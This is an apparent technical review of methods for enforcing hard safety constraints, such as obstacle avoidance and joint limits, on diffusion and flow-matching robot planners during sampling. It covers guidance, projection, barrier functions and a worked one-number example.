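# Enforcing hard constraints on diffusion and other generative planners at sampling time

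## Generative planners and hard constraints

A generative planner samples whole plans or short sequences of actions from a distribution learned from demonstrations. Most current planners are diffusion or flow-matching models, which are also used to generate images and video. The planner starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a robot trajectory. If the training worked, the trajectory resembles those in the demonstrations.

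Robots must obey hard constraints, such as not hitting a glass on the table or turning a joint past its limit. A plan either meets a hard constraint or violates it, and no gain elsewhere makes up for a violation. The plans that meet every constraint form the safe set. Ordinary sampling produces plans that resemble the training data, but it does not guarantee that they fall in the safe set. Retraining a large model for every new obstacle is impractical, so researchers have developed ways to impose constraints during sampling, as the model turns noise into a plan, without changing its weights.

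### From noise to a plan

Training begins with forward noising. Take a plan τ⁰ from the demonstrations, written as a list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise ε of mean zero and variance one:

τⁱ = αᵢ τ⁰ + σᵢ ε

The index i counts noise levels from 0 to N. As i rises, the noise term grows relative to the plan, until τᴺ is almost pure noise. Let pᵢ be the distribution of all noisy plans at level i. Its score is the gradient ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ), which points in the direction that raises the noisy plan's log-probability fastest. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) used a 1982 theorem to show that the reverse of the noising process depends on the data only through these scores. A network that approximates the score at every noise level is therefore enough to run the process backwards.

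Nobody can compute the score directly, because the distribution behind the demonstrations is unknown. Denoising score matching instead adds noise ε to a known plan and trains the network to output −ε/σᵢ, the score of the noisy plan given the clean one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that the network with the smallest average squared error on this task equals the true score of pᵢ. Many implementations predict ε itself, which differs from the score only by the factor −1/σᵢ.

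To generate a plan, the sampler draws τᴺ from a Gaussian and then applies one denoising step after another. In a common version each step is

τⁱ⁻¹ = (τⁱ + βᵢ s(τⁱ, i)) / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ z

where s is the learned score, z is fresh Gaussian noise and βᵢ is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets the amount of noise at step i. The score term pulls the sample towards likely plans, and the fresh noise keeps the draws varied.

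At any point along the way the model also supplies an estimate of where the process will end. Tweedie's formula, which *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) also lists under the names Eddington–Tweedie formula and Masreliez's theorem, gives it in one line:

E[τ⁰ | τⁱ] = (τⁱ + σᵢ² ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ)) / αᵢ

The left-hand side is the clean estimate, an average over every finished plan that the noisy sample could still become. Many constraint methods test this estimate instead of the noisy sample, because asking whether a plan hits an obstacle makes sense for a finished plan but hardly does for a half-noisy one. The average represents the possible plans well if they lie close together, but if half pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, it can run straight through the pillar. Lai and colleagues also give a formula for the spread of the plans around this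 average, which uses the second derivatives of log pᵢ.

Flow matching is the deterministic variant. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to output a velocity v(x, t), and the sampler moves a point x along that velocity from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. The sampler adds no noise along the way, so the starting point alone determines the result. In the simplest version, a straight line connects a noise sample to a demonstration, and the network is trained to match the velocity along that line. Many such lines cross at any given point and the network learns their average velocity, so a sample's path may still bend. With straight training lines, the clean estimate is x + (1 − t) v(x, t).

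Diffusion and flow matching are closely related. The flow matching framework of Lipman and colleagues includes diffusion paths as a special case, and Lai and colleagues show how to convert a velocity into a score and back. For a given noising process, one deterministic sampler and a range of random ones produce the same distribution at every noise level. Constraint methods designed for one family therefore often carry over to the other.

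### Planning time, replanning and the rollout

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied diffusion to planning with a model called Diffuser. Diffuser represents a plan as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step, each holding the robot's state and action at that step. It denoises all columns at once, so it generates the start and end of the plan together.

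Diffusion planners involve two kinds of time. Diffusion time counts denoising steps, and planning time counts the moments in the robot's plan. The usual notation puts diffusion time in the superscript and planning time in the subscript, so sₖⁱ is the state at moment k of the plan after denoising has reached noise level i. What a guarantee means depends on which kind of time it applies to. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a tool in diffusion time that control engineers normally apply in planning time. Its theorem is therefore about the numbers in the array as denoising proceeds, not about the robot's motors.

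A planner also needs the robot's current state and its goal. Diffuser treats this as inpainting, the method image models use to fill in missing pixels. After every denoising step, the sampler overwrites the first state with the robot's true state and, if there is a goal, the last state with the goal. The model fills in the rest of the trajectory. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) instead gives the network camera images as input and generates only actions, so the network doesn't have to predict future states.

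The system built by Chi and colleagues predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part, and then samples again with new images. Diffuser replans after every action. Frequent replanning lets the robot react, and longer chunks keep its motion consistent. The time it takes to compute each sample limits both. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but used 10 on the real robot, which cut the delay to 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

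The rollout is what the robot actually does. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) defines it as the executed beginnings of successive plans, joined end to end. A safe plan does not ensure a safe rollout, partly because the planned states may be physically unreachable. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) calls a trajectory admissible if some permitted action leads from each state to the next, and notes that diffusion models typically generate inadmissible state sequences for robots with fewer motors than directions of movement. The robot then ends up somewhere other than planned, which is one reason such systems replan so often. In one *DDAT* test, a four-legged robot had to follow a planned path between traffic cones without correction along the way, and an ordinary diffusion policy failed.

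Models that output only actions avoid this problem, since the resulting states are reachable by definition. However, a chunk of actions can be safe throughout and still leave the robot in a state from which every continuation is unsafe.

### Why safe demonstrations do not suffice

A planner trained only on safe trajectories can still produce unsafe ones, partly because of error in the learned network. Even a perfect network could produce them. In the flow-matching construction of Lipman and colleagues, the network's target distribution is a narrow Gaussian around each demonstration, and a Gaussian's density is positive everywhere. Plans that pass through an obstacle therefore have some probability, which is usually negligible but higher where demonstrators passed close to the obstacle.

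Recombination probably matters more. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped routes by joining pieces of them. Each denoising step enforces consistency only between neighbouring moments, so pieces from different demonstrations can fit together. This is a large part of why the planner is useful, but it also means that a new route can cross ground that no demonstration crossed, and the data don't show whether that ground is free of obstacles.

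In *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026), a simulated seven-joint arm had to move between two poses among floating spheres, using a flow-matching policy trained on demonstrations from the same layouts used in the test. With no added mechanism to enforce constraints, its safe success rate, the share of rollouts that finish the task and violate no constraint, was 8.9 percent with 10 spheres and 0.8 percent with 16. These crowded scenes are a hard case (with 16 spheres, only 32 of the 120 tasks had a collision-free goal pose), but the results show that training on the test layouts is not enough to make a planner safe.

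Deployment then adds constraints that were absent from the demonstrations. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a wine glass left beside the drawer that a robot has to open. In another of their experiments, an arm picked a cube from a shelf after the experimenters had added obstacles. The unmodified policy still reached the cube in 75.3 percent of 150 tasks, but it collided in 80 percent of the tasks, and its safe success rate was 3.3 percent. Giaretta and colleagues saw the same pattern in a maze with new obstacles, where Diffuser's task score stayed among the highest of the methods compared but its success rate under the constraints was zero over 100 samples. In both experiments, the planner could still do the original task but had no information about the new constraints.

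### The target: a restricted distribution

Let p(τ) be the probability density that the unmodified planner gives to a finished plan τ, and let S be the safe set. The ideal constrained planner samples from

q(τ) = p(τ) · 1[τ ∈ S] / Z

The bracketed term, the indicator, is 1 for a safe plan and 0 for any other. Z, the acceptance probability, is the probability that a single unmodified draw lands in S. The formula removes the unsafe plans and rescales the probabilities of the rest to total one, keeping their proportions unchanged.

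The formula is a special case of the one Janner and colleagues used from the start, which multiplies the planner's density by a function h(τ) that encodes what the user wants. For a pinned goal, h selects the plans that end there, and for a hard constraint it is the indicator. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) uses a target of the same form, as do Bhattacharya and colleagues. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) describes the hard-constraint target as the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint holding, and contrasts it with methods that only add a penalty for violations, which in general leave some probability outside the safe set.

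There is a good mathematical reason to prefer q to other safe distributions. Let r be any distribution whose samples all lie in S. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, splits as

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ q) − log Z

The last term is the same for every r, and the first term on the right is zero only when r equals q. Of all the distributions that never violate the constraint, q is therefore the closest to the one the planner learned.

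In the definition, the indicator enforces safety, meaning that no sample may fall outside S. The factor p(τ) accounts for plausibility, meaning that samples should remain likely under the unmodified planner. Researchers usually measure plausibility by log-likelihood, but this is only a partial check because a sampler that always returned the single most likely safe plan would score very well while losing all the variety in q.

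The formula accounts for task success only through p, on the assumption that plans resembling successful demonstrations also succeed. That assumption can fail when an obstacle blocks the usual routes, and the rollout may depart from the plan anyway, so experimenters have to measure task success separately, on rollouts. Some methods also include a preference, expressed as a cost that the user supplies. *HardFlow* (2025) and Giaretta and colleagues both aim for samples that are safe, close to the learned distribution, and low in that cost.

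The target q is less useful when Z is very small. If the constraint blocks every route the demonstrators used, q contains only plans from the far tails of the model's distribution, where it had almost no data, so staying faithful to the planner is worth little. If Z is exactly zero, q is undefined.

### A one-number example

A very small planner makes these ideas concrete, and it returns in later sections. Its plan is one number x, the sideways offset at which a robot passes an obstacle. Negative values lie to the left. Nine demonstrators in ten went left, and the planner has learned

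p(x) = 0.9 N(−1, 0.1²) + 0.1 N(1, 0.1²)

which is a tall bell curve around −1 and a low one around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Real policies have the same structure. In a block-pushing task of Chi and colleagues, the robot could go round the block on either side, and their policy learned both routes and kept to one of them within each rollout.

Now an obstacle appears that the demonstrators never met. It comes in two versions, and either one removes the favoured route.

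| | Narrow obstacle | Wide obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked offsets | −1.5 to −0.5 | everything below 0.5 |
| Acceptance probability Z | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Restricted distribution q | almost exactly N(1, 0.1²) | almost exactly N(1, 0.1²) |
| Distance from x = −1 to the nearest safe offset | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In both cases the correct answer is, for practical purposes, to go right. With the narrow obstacle, only about five millionths of q lies anywhere else. However, the narrow obstacle leaves safe offsets close to the old route on both sides, which the planner would almost never choose. With the wide obstacle, the nearest safe offset is at the foot of the right-hand curve.

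Safety and plausibility need to be measured separately. For example, the offset x = 0 clears the narrow obstacle, but it lies ten standard deviations from either route, so its log-density under the planner is about −49, compared with −0.9 at x = 1.

Such a value occurs during ordinary sampling as a clean estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, α is 1, and the current noisy sample is 0.286, the score is about −1.09, and Tweedie's formula gives 0.286 − 0.25 × 1.09, or roughly 0.01. The two routes are equally likely here, so the estimate falls halfway between them, but the finished plan will lie near −1 or near 1. A test of the clean estimate would pass with the narrow obstacle and fail with the wide one, although in both cases the sample has an even chance of ending in a collision.

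### Where each mechanism acts

Some mechanisms act during denoising. Guidance adds the gradient of a cost to each step, projection replaces the sample with the nearest point of the safe set, and control barrier functions limit how each step may change the sample. All of them start from noise that, as Xiao and colleagues note, very probably violates the constraints.

Other mechanisms act on the finished sample. Rejection discards an unsafe plan and draws again until a plan is safe. This samples exactly from q but takes 1/Z draws on average. Projection can also be applied once, to the finished plan. Some methods then add noise to the projected plan and denoise it again.

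A shield is a mechanism outside the planner that checks each action just before the robot executes it and replaces any action that fails the check. A safety filter is a shield that changes a failing action as little as possible. A shield can work with any kind of planner because it does not need access to the denoising process.

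## Guidance by a cost gradient

Guidance adds a small push to each denoising step in the direction that lowers a cost C(τ), which the user defines for finished plans τ. For an obstacle, C could be the squared depth of the planned path inside it, summed over all time steps. Any differentiable cost works, which helps explain why Bhattacharya and colleagues describe guidance as the most common way to steer a trained policy.

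### One guided step

A guided step from noise level i to level i − 1 has four parts:

1. The network computes the score at the noisy sample τⁱ, and Tweedie's formula turns it into the clean estimate, written τ̂.
2. The sampler evaluates the cost of that estimate, C(τ̂).
3. The sampler differentiates the cost with respect to the noisy sample. Because τ̂ depends on τⁱ through the network, this means backpropagating through the network, as in training.
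4. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a scale ηᵢ.

*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) writes the result as

τⁱ⁻¹ = μ(τⁱ, i) − ηᵢ ∇C(τ̂(τⁱ)) + noise

where μ is the mean of the unmodified step and the gradient is taken with respect to τⁱ.

The idea comes from image generation. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which uses a second network trained to recognise the desired content y in noisy images. By Bayes' rule, the score of the images that show y is the ordinary score plus ∇ log p(y | τⁱ), and the classifier supplies this second term. Every new condition then needs a new classifier. Diffusion posterior sampling, which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues developed to reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements, removed that need by using the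 clean estimate. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives the approximation that connects the two methods:

∇ log p(y | τⁱ) ≈ −γ ∇C(τ̂(τⁱ))

The number γ is a guidance scale that the user sets by hand.

### The exact correction

For a hard constraint, the condition y is that the finished plan lies in the safe set S. Let hᵢ(τⁱ) be the probability of this, given the current noisy sample:

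hᵢ(τⁱ) = P(τ⁰ ∈ S | τⁱ)

Imagine adding noise to a large number of the planner's plans and then keeping only the noisy samples that came from safe ones. Those samples have density qᵢ(τⁱ) = pᵢ(τⁱ) hᵢ(τⁱ) / Z, where Z is the acceptance probability. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant Z:

∇ log qᵢ = ∇ log pᵢ + ∇ log hᵢ

A sampler that uses this sum in place of the score reverses the noising of safe plans alone, so apart from numerical error its output follows the restricted distribution q. This construction is Doob's h-transform, the general way to condition a random process on where it ends. At each denoising step, it multiplies the probability of each possible move by hᵢ₋₁ at the new sample divided by hᵢ at the old one, which favours moves that make a safe ending more likely.

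Giaretta and colleagues approach the same problem through optimal control. They look for the smallest extra drift, measured by its average squared size, that guarantees the final plan is safe. When nothing else is being minimised, the solution is Doob's correction. Finding it exactly requires solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a partial differential equation that can rarely be solved for plans with so many dimensions.

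Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion with Trust Sampling*, explain the obstacle in terms of sampling. The probability hᵢ is an average over every finished plan that the noisy sample could still become, and estimating it would take many denoising runs at each step. Guidance therefore replaces the average of a function by the function's value at the average plan:

E[f(τ⁰) | τⁱ] ≈ f(τ̂), with f(τ) = exp(−γ C(τ))

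The difference between the two sides is called Jensen's gap. According to *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026), the swap is exact only when the function inside the average is affine (linear plus a constant). Particle methods, which run many samples in parallel and reweight them, can correct some of the error, but they usually compute their intermediate weights from the same clean estimate.

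### The correction in the one-number example

The planner from the previous section passes an obstacle on the left, at an offset near −1, 90 percent of the time and on the right, near 1, the other 10 percent. Suppose that partway through sampling the signal scale α is 0.6, the noise scale σ is 0.8 and the noisy sample is 0. This sample is midway between the two routes, so the original odds still hold and 10 percent of the plans it could lead to are safe. The score is −0.75, and Tweedie's formula gives a clean estimate of 0.64 × (−0.75) / 0.6, or about −0.80. That offset is inside both the narrow obstacle, which blocks −1.5 to −0.5, and the wide one, which blocks everything below 0.5.

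The exact correction is the score of the right-hand route alone minus the score of the whole mixture. The noisy version of the right-hand route is a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and variance 0.6436, so its score at 0 is 0.6 / 0.6436 = 0.93. The correction is therefore 0.93 − (−0.75) = 1.68. Adding it to the original score moves the clean estimate from −0.80 to 0.99, onto the safe route. The correction is nearly the same for both obstacles because both leave the same plausible plans.

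The plug-in gradient, which guidance uses instead, depends on the shape of the obstacle. Let the cost be the squared distance from the clean estimate to the nearest safe offset. The estimate moves by 0.34 for each unit that the noisy sample moves, which gives:

| | Narrow obstacle | Wide obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the clean estimate to the nearest safe offset | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Plug-in push | 0.20 γ | 0.89 γ |
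| Exact correction | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Scale γ at which the two agree | 8.3 | 1.9 |

No single scale suits both obstacles, and even these values are right only for this sample at this noise level. Guidance also stops too early for the narrow obstacle. If it pushes the noisy sample to 0.58, the clean estimate reaches the obstacle's edge at −0.5, so the cost falls to zero and the push stops. At that point, three quarters of the plans within reach still collide, and the exact correction is still 1.41.

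### Why a sharper cost makes matters worse

A cost that represents a hard constraint exactly would be zero for safe plans and infinite for the rest, but it would have no useful gradient. If a planned path runs through the middle of a glass, moving it by a millimetre leaves it unsafe, so the cost stays infinite and doesn't show which way to move the path. The exact probability hᵢ does have a gradient, because averaging over many possible plans smooths out the jump between safe and unsafe, but the plug-in method evaluates only one plan.

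Guidance therefore needs a smooth substitute. For the wide obstacle, take a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 around the edge at 0.5:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 0.5) / w))

A smaller width w makes the ramp steeper and closer to the real constraint. The table compares two ways of computing the gradient of the logarithm for the same noisy sample as before. One averages f over all plans within reach, and the other evaluates f at the clean estimate.

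| Width w | Averaged over the plans within reach | At the clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.68 | 34 |

The averaged gradient and the plug-in gradient nearly agree when the ramp is gentle, but a gentle ramp approximates the constraint poorly. As the ramp steepens, the averaged gradient converges to the correct value, while the plug-in gradient grows without limit.

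Huang and colleagues derive a bound that explains this. If a and b are the lowest and highest values of the second derivative of f, then for a plan consisting of one number

(a/2) Var(τ⁰ | τⁱ) ≤ E[f(τ⁰) | τⁱ] − f(τ̂) ≤ (b/2) Var(τ⁰ | τⁱ)

The possible error grows with the curvature of f and with the spread of the plans that sampling could still produce. The curvature is extreme at a hard boundary, and the spread is largest early in sampling, before the route is determined.

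Bhattacharya and colleagues show how this can affect a seven-joint robot arm that must reach a point with its gripper facing down. Many joint positions put the gripper at the same point. In one of their examples, two such positions place it within 0.02 mm of the same spot, but the average of their joint angles places it 31 cm away. When a clean estimate blends the two, the sampler computes the cost gradient at an arm position that satisfies neither part of the task. Changing the guidance scale can't fix this, because the sampler still computes the gradient at the wrong position.

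The network also adds errors. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that effective guidance has to start at the earliest, noisiest steps, where the accuracy of the clean estimate determines how easily samples drift away from the data. If the network predicts the noise, computing the clean estimate requires dividing by αᵢ, which magnifies the network's errors when αᵢ is small. In their image experiments, guided samples stayed closest to the data when the network predicted the clean image directly. Even an accurate estimate may not be enough, because guidance depends on the gradient, and *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) points out that a function can closely match another's values without closely matching its gradient.

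### No certificate of safety

Even if guidance had none of these errors and sampled exactly from its softened target, which is proportional to p(τ) exp(−γ C(τ)), some plans would still collide. In the one-number example with the narrow obstacle and the squared-distance cost, 63 percent collide at γ = 10 and about 0.25 percent at γ = 100. Raising γ lowers the share but never brings it to zero, and in a real sampler it also magnifies the error of the plug-in gradient.

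In maze experiments by Giaretta and colleagues, guidance reduced constraint violations but did not reliably eliminate them. The average violation count fell from 46 to 26 in one maze and from 104 to 51 in another. Only 4 of 100 samples succeeded under the constraints in the first maze, and none did in the second.

### Trust Sampling

Huang and colleagues keep the plug-in gradient but limit how far the sampler follows it. At each denoising step, their method, Trust Sampling, computes the ordinary mean and then takes several gradient steps of fixed length from it, recalculating the clean estimate each time. Two rules determine when these gradient steps stop, and the method then adds the fresh noise.

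The first is a cap on the number of gradient steps, which can rise as sampling proceeds. The variance bound implies that the clean estimate is less reliable at high noise, so the sampler should follow its gradient less there. In an image-sharpening test with a budget of 600 network evaluations, a cap that rose from 0 to 4 gave better images than a constant cap of 2.

The second rule checks whether the sample still resembles the network's training inputs. Random Gaussian noise in many dimensions has a nearly fixed length, about 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. If the length of the network's noise prediction exceeds a threshold, the sample probably no longer resembles those inputs, and the loop ends. Thresholds between 440 and 442 worked well in the sharpening test. This check saved 10 to 20 percent of the network evaluations on images but had no significant effect on human motion.

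For human motion, the researchers guided a model so that the body's root point followed a given path. The typical error was 2.6 cm, against 13 cm for diffusion posterior sampling with the same amount of computation. That is a clear improvement for animation, but the error would still violate a hard constraint. The researchers also tested whether the motion avoided three spheres, but they judged the results only by eye and reported no collision rate.

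When there are several routes, a cap that rises as the noise falls has a drawback because it allows few steps early in sampling, when the route is decided. In the one-number example, the sample goes left or right early. Once it has settled near −1, its clean estimate is reliable, but the gradient points to the nearest edge of the narrow obstacle, at −1.5 or −0.5, and neither edge is a plausible plan.

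*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses the opposite schedule. It limits the size of each correction, loosely at high noise and more tightly as the noise falls, to keep the sample close to the model's distribution, which is broad at first and narrow at the end. The two schedules address different errors, and neither makes the clean estimate more reliable for judging which route is safe.

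### Costs shaped by barrier functions

A cost based on distance alone ignores how fast the robot is approaching an obstacle. Mizuta and Leung (2024), in *CoBL-Diffusion*, build one from a control barrier function instead. For a pedestrian at distance d and a barrier radius r, their function is b = d² − r², which is non-negative outside the radius. The barrier condition is

db/dt + κ(b) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The robot may approach quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as b shrinks, and at b = 0 it may not come any closer. The left-hand side serves as a reward, and the sampler follows its gradient only at moments of the plan where it is not yet positive. Guidance can therefore act before the robot enters the radius. A second reward, built in the same way from the squared distance to the goal, draws the robot towards its destination.

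The model generates only controls, and the sampler computes the states from the robot's equations of motion. The barrier condition therefore applies in planning time, unlike the one used by Xiao and colleagues.

Mizuta and Leung trained the model on recorded pedestrian paths and tested it in a simulated scene with eight pedestrians from another dataset. When the robot was given the pedestrians' future paths, it collided in 0.5 percent of 200 runs, compared with 42.5 percent when a plain distance reward replaced the barrier reward. When it was given only their current positions and velocities, the collision rate with the barrier reward rose to 19.5 percent. Generating a plan for 8 seconds of movement took 4.8 seconds on average.

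If the reward is positive at every moment of the plan, the barrier theorem guarantees that the robot avoids collision, provided the motion model and the predicted pedestrian paths are right. But guidance does not ensure that the reward becomes positive. Mizuta and Leung chose guidance over solving a constrained optimisation problem at each step, partly to save time and partly because that problem may have no solution. The results also depend heavily on tuning. A version of the rewards designed for discrete time steps, which in principle fits a sampled plan better, collided in 48 percent of the runs. Mizuta and Leung suggest that the goal reward had a stronger influence in that version.

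### Denoising as approximate projection

The usual guided step denoises first and then adds the cost gradient, so nothing in that step corrects a push away from realistic plans. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, reverse the order. They work with α = 1 and write D(x) for the clean estimate made from x. Their update is

τⁱ⁻¹ = (1 − ε) τⁱ + ε D(τⁱ − η ∇C(τⁱ))

where ε is the fraction by which the noise level falls in one step. The gradient step lowers the cost, and the denoiser then pulls the result back towards the data. The method evaluates the cost on the noisy sample itself, so it needs no backpropagation through the network.

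The analysis treats the denoiser as an approximate projection onto the set that the training data occupy. If that set is bounded and convex and the data cover it without gaps, the clean estimate differs from the nearest point of the set by at most a constant times σ. For a smooth curved surface, a similar bound holds close to the surface. As the noise falls, the update therefore approaches projected gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a cost over a set. On convex sets, each step multiplies the sample's distance from the set by 1 − ε. If the cost is also strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, the sample approaches the lowest-cost point of the set at a geometric rate. For other smooth costs, the theorem guarantees only that some step comes close to a point where the cost can't be lowered locally.

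These results assume an exact denoiser, training data that faithfully represent the feasible set, a deterministic sampler and a particular noise schedule. In one test with an exact denoiser, the goal was to follow heart-shaped and wavy curves. Ordinary guidance produced plans close to the curves, but the rollouts strayed far from the plans. With the reversed order, plan and rollout nearly coincided, but tracking was slightly less accurate.

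The set in these theorems is the one the planner learned, for example all physically possible motions. A new obstacle is represented only in the cost, which the method lowers but may not bring to zero. The theorems also give no reason to expect that a sample near a blocked route will move to an open one, because two separate routes do not form a convex set and the result for curved surfaces is local.

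### Where guidance works

Guidance works best when the cost changes slowly across the plans the sampler can still reach and those plans lie close together. Costs that express preferences, such as for a smoother path, a lower speed or a hand that follows a given curve, often meet the first condition. A small error in meeting such a preference does little harm, so it matters less that guidance provides no certificate. Guidance also suits costs that define no safe set to project onto, such as the output of a learned critic, a network that scores actions by their expected reward.

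Cost-gradient guidance can also handle obstacles when one safe route dominates. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested a two-dimensional navigation policy with six obstacle layouts, choosing the best guidance scale for each. In the three layouts with one dominant safe corridor, between 98 and 100 percent of rollouts reached the goal without collision. In two others, where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used, 15 and 7 percent did.

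Combining obstacle avoidance and a preference in one weighted cost worked badly. When the same researchers asked the policy to avoid obstacles while staying near a height of 0.7, small guidance scales led to collisions. The larger scales they tried prevented collisions, but the policy still missed the height by 0.15 or more on average, against a tolerance of 0.05. It is safer to use guidance for the preference and enforce the hard constraint with a separate mechanism.

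## Projection onto the safe set

Guidance pushes a sample towards the safe set S without ensuring that it gets there. Projection puts it there directly, by replacing a plan τ with the nearest safe plan:

Π(τ) = argmin ‖y − τ‖², over all y in S

The squared distance adds up the squared changes to every number in the plan. A plan that already satisfies the constraints stays as it is. The formula doesn't include the planner's density p(τ), so the nearest safe plan can be one that the planner would almost never produce.

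### Computing the nearest safe plan

For some constraints, the projection has a closed form. To enforce a joint limit, the sampler sets any angle beyond the limit to the limit. If a plan τ violates a linear constraint a·y ≤ b, the nearest plan that meets it is τ − a(a·τ − b)/‖a‖². A point inside a round obstacle moves outward along the radius to the edge. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024) used similar shortcuts outside robotics in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*. For example, to generate images of a porous material with a prescribed number of dark pixels, they changed the pixels closest to the brightness threshold until the count was right.

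Other constraints require a solver. If S is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two safe plans is also safe, there is exactly one nearest safe plan and standard solvers find it reliably. Solvers stop within a small tolerance of the exact answer, so the plan they return may slightly violate the constraint. Tightening the constraint slightly before solving can prevent this.

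Obstacles usually make the safe set non-convex, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to its right may run through the obstacle. A solver then improves the given plan locally, so it may stop at a safe plan far from the nearest one, or at an unsafe plan that no small change improves.

Projecting each point of the path separately avoids the solver but can leave the path crossing an obstacle. Suppose a path runs almost through the centre of a round pillar, with one point just before the centre and the next just after it. Separate projections move the first point back to the near side and the second forward to the far side, so the line between them still crosses the pillar. Christopher and colleagues therefore required every line segment to clear the obstacles and solved for all the points together.

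### Projection once, at the end

The option that takes the least computation is to sample as usual and project only the finished plan. In the one-number example, 90 percent of the samples lie near −1, where both obstacles block them. With the narrow obstacle, projection moves half of these to −0.5 and half to −1.5. With the wide obstacle, it moves all of them to 0.5. Each of these edges is five standard deviations from the centre of the nearest route, so the density at the edge is about 4 millionths of that route's peak. All the plans are now safe, but about 90 percent of them lie on an obstacle's edge, where the restricted distribution q has almost no probability.

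Christopher and colleagues observed a similar loss of realism in images. They measured it with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. For the porous material, the distance was 41.7 with a single projection at the end and 30.7 with projection throughout sampling. For short videos of a falling object, whose position in each frame had to follow the law of gravity, the distances were 52.5 and 26.5, respectively.

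The path-planning test used two maps with added obstacles that had been absent during training. An existing diffusion planner found a collision-free path in 77.1 percent of single attempts on one map and 53.3 percent on the other. Passing its paths to an optimisation solver did not change either success rate, which suggests the solver repaired none of the paths that collided.

### Projection at every step

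Projected Diffusion Models, the method that Christopher and colleagues proposed, applies the projection throughout sampling. At each noise level, from the highest to the lowest, the sampler repeats four operations M times:

1. It draws fresh Gaussian noise z.
2. The network computes the score s(τ, i) at the current sample.
3. The sampler moves to U(τ) = τ + γᵢ s(τ, i) + √(2γᵢ) z.
4. It projects the result onto S.

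The step size γᵢ is proportional to σᵢ², so the steps shrink as the noise falls. With the researchers' settings of 10 noise levels and M = 100, one sample needs up to 1,000 projections.

Their convergence theorem is about how far an update strays from the safe set. Let Error be the squared distance to S. After enough repetitions at a given noise level,

E[Error(U(Π(τ)))] ≤ E[Error(U(τ))]

On average, an update that starts from a projected sample ends no farther outside the safe set than one that starts from the unprojected sample. The theorem requires S to be convex. It also assumes a convex score, although the proof relies on a slightly different condition, a convex objective, which means that the log-density has a single peak. Under a first corollary, the error of one update falls below any chosen level as the step size shrinks. Under a second, the final plan is feasible for any density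 if S is convex, because the sampler's last operation is a projection and convex projections are solvable.

None of these results implies that the samples follow q. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that does, but it requires a bounded convex safe set and a log-concave density, which again has only one peak. For more general densities, the paper proves that the sampler comes close to a stationary point, where the update no longer moves the sample on average, but the proof uses an inequality that holds only for convex sets. A planner that has learned several routes around obstacles usually has neither a convex safe set nor a log-concave density.

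The one-number example fails the density condition because it has two routes. Projection at every step still works well for the wide obstacle but badly for the narrow one. This difference comes from the direction of the score at the obstacle's edge, where projection places the sample. The table gives the score with the signal scale α fixed at 1, and a positive score pushes the sample to the right.

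| Noise level σ | Wide obstacle, edge at 0.5 | Narrow obstacle, edge at −0.5 | Narrow obstacle, edge at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.7 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| 0.1 | +25 | −25 | +25 |

At high noise, the score at the wide obstacle's edge points left, towards the popular route, and projection holds the sample at 0.5. Below a noise level of about 0.54, the right-hand route dominates there and the score changes sign. The sample moves away from the edge and settles near 1, the correct answer.

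At both edges of the narrow obstacle, the score points into the obstacle at every noise level, because the blocked route at −1 is always the closest likely plan. Each denoising step pushes the sample into the obstacle, and each projection returns it to the edge. Random noise can still carry the sample across to the right-hand route while the noise level is high, but this becomes extremely unlikely as the level falls, so the share of trapped samples depends on the noise schedule.

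Researchers call part of a plan a local trap when projection holds it at an obstacle's edge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used projection to sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian with a disc removed, as most of the samples gathered on the disc's boundary. Some samplers add noise to a projected plan and denoise it again, which gives a trapped sample another chance to leave.

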